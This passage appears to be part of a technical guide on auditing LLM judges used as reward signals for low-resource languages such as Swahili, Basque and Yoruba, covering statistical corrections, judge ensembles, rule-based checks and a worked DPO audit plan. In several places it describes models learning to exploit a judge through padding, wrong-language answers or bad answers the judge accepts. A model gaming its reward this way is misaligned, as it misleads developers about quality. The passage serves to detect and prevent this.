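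The agreement rate alone isn't enough to check a reward signal. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with 70% agreement can overstate or understate a model's win rate by as much as 30 points.

Small samples can miss rare failures. If none of 200 sampled answers is in the wrong language, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and training can make a rare failure common. A language identifier can check many thousands of outputs with almost no effort, so speakers' time is better spent on problems a program can't detect.

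### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many model labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human labels to measure the model's average error, then subtract that error from its average on the unlabelled data. With a weight $\lambda$ that later versions added, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

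Suppose a developer wants to know how often Swahili speakers prefer a trained model to the original model. The trained model's win rate on $n$ pairs is $\bar Y$ according to speakers and $\bar f_n$ according to the judge. On $N$ other pairs, its win rate according to the judge is $\bar f_N$. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1.

Suppose the speakers prefer the trained model on 52% of 200 pairs. On the same pairs, the judge prefers it 60% of the time and agrees with the speakers 70% of the time. The judge also prefers the trained model on 62% of 5,000 other pairs.

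| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | 1.3 points |
| Speakers alone | 52% | 6.9 points |
| Combined, $\lambda = 1$ | 54% | 7.6 points |
| Combined, $\lambda = 0.39$ | 52.8% | 6.4 points |

Using the judge alone gives the most precise estimate, but that estimate is probably wrong. With a judge this weak, the original method is less precise than ignoring the judge. A weight of 0.39 minimises the margin of error, but the 5,000 model labels then add only as much precision as about 36 extra human labels would.

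Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's and the speakers' verdicts. If both choose each option about half the time, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

| Agreement | Correlation | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 16% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 36% |
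| 90% | 0.8 | 64% |

The method therefore saves the fewest labels in the languages where judges are weakest. Dorner and colleagues also prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can save more than half the labels. That limit probably applies to self-rewarding loops, where a model judges its own outputs.

Correcting the judge's scores with human labels is still worthwhile. On translation data from 2022 to 2024, Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from an LLM judge's scores alone, and these contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Adding human labels brought that figure close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human labels alone. All six datasets cover well-resourced languages.

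The method works even if the judge is inaccurate, but the labelled pairs must be a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones. Developers often break this assumption by sending speakers the pairs on which a judge seems unsure. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods for evaluating AI assume a fixed sampling scheme, though some newer ones let earlier labels guide which items are labelled next.

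The judge must also be independent of the labels, so a developer can't tune the judge's prompt on the same 200 pairs. The method treats speakers' verdicts as the truth, so if both speakers are from one city, it estimates that city's preferences. With very small samples, the standard significance test can produce too many false positives. Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead, which randomly flips the signs of the observed differences to see how often chance would produce a gap as large.

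### Why old labels expire

Human labels collected before training may not be valid afterwards, because the model's outputs have changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies a correction that uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ (the share of good answers it accepts) and specificity $q_0$ (the share of bad answers it rejects). If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of all answers, the corrected share of good answers is

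$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge starts with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and half of a model's answers are good. Training then teaches the model to write bad answers that the judge accepts, so specificity falls to 0.6 while the share of good answers stays at half. The judge now accepts 60% of answers. With the original sensitivity and specificity, the formula estimates that 67% of answers are good, although the true share is still 50%.

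Fiedler found a real case in English, on biology questions. The denominator, which measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying one model's correction to both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The models were unrelated, but a model could differ in the same way before and after optimisation against the judge.

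### Tests that need no new human labels

A developer with no speakers of the language can still catch a very bad judge. KC's BabelJudge does this by checking whether a judge prefers good answers to damaged copies. The program makes the copies by dropping, shuffling or repeating sentences, changing numbers, or removing names. It applies each type of damage at two levels of severity, which makes 100 pairs per language.

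The reliability score combines four measurements:

$$R = (0.6\,a + 0.4\,c)\,(1 - 0.8\,|\Delta|)\,\big(1 - 0.7\max(0,\,2v-1)\big)$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, $c$ is the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders, $\Delta$ is the difference in the original's win rate between the two orders, and $v$ is how often the judge prefers a padded copy. In Swahili, $a = 0.66$, $c = 0.48$, $\Delta = -0.08$ and $v = 0.175$, so $R = 0.588 \times 0.936 \times 1 = 0.55$.

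| Language | Accuracy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.714 |
| English | 0.815 | 0.700 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.550 |

Swahili's composite score is 16 points below Hindi's, which is a 23% drop, not the 23-point gap KC describes. The accuracy gap is slightly larger, at 17.5 points, which contradicts KC's argument that accuracy understates the gap and means the composite adds little here. The composite's weights are KC's own choice, and its penalty for padding applies only when a judge prefers more than half of the padded copies. A judge that guessed would score about 0.5, so the Swahili result is close to chance.

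The results cover only one small, compressed judge and four languages. The damage is also cruder than most errors in training. A judge that detects a missing sentence may still miss an unnatural phrase, so a good score doesn't show that the judge is safe to use as a reward. The program finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have, so the severity of the damage may vary by language.

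Testing a judge on deliberately damaged answers is more useful when the damage matches failures that training is known to produce. A developer could replace a Kazakh answer with a Russian one, repeat a translation within the same answer, or back-translate a native speaker's paragraph. A judge that prefers any of these to the original has a weakness that training could exploit.

Two other tests need no new labels but are harder to interpret. One compares scores between related languages, as Chung and Freienthal did, but a difference may only mean that the models write worse in one of them. The other scores judges on a translated test set, so the results also depend on the translator. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of judges that assess answers about images, one judge's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.1% when a weaker model translated the test. The weaker translation preserved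 the ranking of judges, so translated tests may be better for choosing a judge than for measuring its accuracy.

### Training a judge for the language

Another option is to train a judge on evaluations in the target language, as Zubiaga and colleagues did for Basque. They trained on 100,000 GPT-generated English evaluations and their Spanish and Basque translations. The in-domain test was made in the same way as the training data and uses GPT-4o's intended scores. The out-of-domain test uses the human scores given to the English originals. The table shows correlations with those scores in English, Spanish and Basque.

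| Judge | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, tuned | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B, not tuned | 0.80 / 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, tuned | 0.83 / 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.44 / 0.35 / 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2, not tuned | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.58 / 0.61 |

Latxa is a version of Llama adapted to Basque. On the in-domain test, the small tuned judge matched GPT-5.2 in English and Spanish and beat it in Basque. Elsewhere the study reports lower scores for the same judge in Spanish (0.72) and Basque (0.74), which would put it behind GPT-5.2 in Spanish but still ahead in Basque. When the test changed, GPT-5.2 was far better in every language, and tuning made the 70-billion-parameter judge worse. With each pass through the training data, that judge gave the top score of 5 to more answers.

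The in-domain result partly measures how closely a judge's scores match those of GPT models. A large general model is the safer choice for a developer without human scores in the target language.

Two findings that take less work to apply may carry over better. Training a Basque-adapted model on the English evaluations worked better on the in-domain test than training a general model on Basque translations of them (0.76 versus 0.72). Judges also did better on that test when the instructions and scoring criteria stayed in English, but this advantage mostly disappeared on the human-scored test.

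The best prompt language may also depend on the judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared four open judges on 12,565 human-scored translations from the African-language data behind SSA-COMET. Instructions in the target language raised Gemma 3's correlation with the human scores from 0.41 to 0.46 but lowered Aya Expanse's from 0.33 to 0.22. Developers should therefore test a prompt with the judge they plan to use.

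### Other repairs compared

| Repair | Main cost | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several judges | more model calls | random errors, one model's quirks | errors the judges share |
| Translation into English before judging | a translation of every answer | misread content, if the translation is good | poor grammar, tone and wording |
| Rule-based checks | some programming | wrong language, copying, padding | failures nobody anticipated |
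| Native-speaker preference data | many hours of speakers' time | wrong ideas of what speakers prefer | errors on topics the data don't cover |

**Several judges** can't average away a bias they share. Write judge $j$'s score as $s_j = q + b + e_j$, where $q$ is true quality, $b$ is a bias all the judges share and $e_j$ is the judge's own error. The average of $k$ scores is

$$\bar s = q + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

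The last term shrinks as $k$ grows, but $b$ doesn't change. If three judges each mislabel 20% of pairs independently, a majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If they all mislabel the same pairs, the vote is unanimous on every pair but still wrong on 20%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

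where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39 on an English reasoning task, so they were worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%. Fu and Liu's multilingual ensemble likewise seldom beat its best member.

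Other panels did somewhat better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provide only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but together they still beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another prompt. The correlations could well be higher in a low-resource language, where models share more of their training text.

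**Translating into English first** lets a judge work in its best language. In the study by Mehrabi and colleagues, however, it lowered all four judges' correlation with human scores on the African-language data, from an average of 0.37 to 0.27. The judges used models from 2024 and early 2025 and translated the text themselves, so a stronger translator might do better.

Even a perfect translation hides some errors. If the translator corrects a grammatical mistake or softens a harsh word such as *utoto*, the problem is missing from the text the judge scores. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), a judge gave similar verdicts on original and translated answers in most languages, but in Zulu it gave more extreme verdicts on the translations. Translation is best used only for judging facts and relevance.

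**Rule-based checks** are the cheapest repair and, as the language check in WALAR showed, can rescue a metric that ruins a model by itself. *Translate-R1* (2026) puts several around an LLM judge. A summary gets no reward if it copies more than half of its sentences, and an answer to an instruction gets none if it is in English instead of the target language. Once a summary is more than twice as long as the reference, its reward is multiplied by

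$$e^{-0.5(r-2)}$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the two lengths. A summary four times as long as the reference keeps only 37% of its reward. Unlike the median-based penalty on Thai headlines, this one still works if every summary grows, though each training item needs a reference.

**Preference data from native speakers** can correct errors that no model recognises. *IndoPref* (2025) provides Indonesian prompts that fluent speakers wrote, with human preferences between responses, and argues that prompts translated from English may lack natural phrasing and local relevance. *RELIC* (2025) considers large collections of this kind too expensive for low-resource Indian languages, so it gives a reward model examples from better-resourced languages, selected to show the difference between good and bad responses. In Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, this improved accuracy by 12.8% over using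 no examples. But the preferences come from English datasets, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned what Bodo speakers prefer.

A developer who can collect only about 1,000 human judgments should probably use them to check the reward signal, since that is too few to train most reward models but enough for a useful audit.

### A worked audit in Yoruba

Suppose a developer plans up to three rounds of DPO on Yoruba questions, with an LLM judge choosing the preferred answers. Two Yoruba speakers can make 1,050 judgments, which takes 35 hours at two minutes per judgment.

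| Stage | Pairs | Judgments | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 400 | 5 points |
| After each round | 150 | 150 | 8 points |
| Final check | 200 | 200 | 7 points |

Yoruba speakers should write the prompts for the check. The answers should come from the model about to be trained and be paired as they will be in training, because a judge that can spot nonsense may still fail to pick the better of two similar answers. The speakers see each pair in random order, without the judge's verdict, and choose the better answer overall and, separately, the more natural one. Both speakers label the same 100 pairs and split the other 200. The developer should also record how well the speakers know Yoruba, which is on the checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

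Researchers can estimate the judge's accuracy from how often it agrees with the speakers and how often the speakers agree with each other. If the speakers agree on 75% of pairs and their errors are independent, each is right about 85% of the time, so a perfect judge would match one speaker on only about 85% of pairs. A judge that matches a speaker on 70% of pairs is then right about 78% of the time.

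The developer then sorts the roughly 90 disagreements by which answer is longer, which sounds translated and which contains English. If the judge tends to err in one direction, such as favoring the longer answer, a rule or a new prompt may help. The developer should design the fix using 200 of the pairs and test it on the remaining 100, since any fix will look good on the pairs used to design it. If the judge's agreement with the native speakers can't be distinguished from 50%, the developer shouldn't use it to label the training data.

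**When to stop.** After each round, the speakers compare the new model with the last accepted version on 150 new prompts. The developer keeps the new model only if it wins at least 58% of comparisons, the lowest rate that clearly beats 50% in a sample of that size. Otherwise the developer stops training and goes back to the last accepted version. A model with a true win rate of 58% would fail this strict rule about half the time. But wrongly accepting a round can do more damage than wrongly rejecting one, as the collapse of the English self-rewarding loop after its third round suggests.

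The same 150 pairs show whether the judge is getting worse on the new outputs, although they can only reliably detect a drop in agreement of about 10 points or more. If the new model's win rate is 70% according to the judge but 51% according to the speakers, the model is probably exploiting the judge. A program also checks thousands of outputs for the wrong language, increasing length and shrinking vocabulary. A clear rise in wrong-language answers is enough reason to stop before the speakers have responded.

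The speakers' judgments of naturalness should never be used as training labels or to decide which version to keep. Naturalness is a good measure to reserve for independent checks because LLM judges agree with people least on it, and because it would suffer first if the reward favored translated wording. A set of Yoruba questions with answer keys can serve as a second independent check by measuring correctness.

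The final check compares the chosen model with the original on 200 prompts that played no part in earlier decisions. Earlier results can't replace this check because the developer kept the versions that happened to do well in them. If speakers prefer the new model's answers overall but find the original's more natural, the new model probably gives better content in worse Yoruba, and the next labels should come from people who can tell which answers sound natural.
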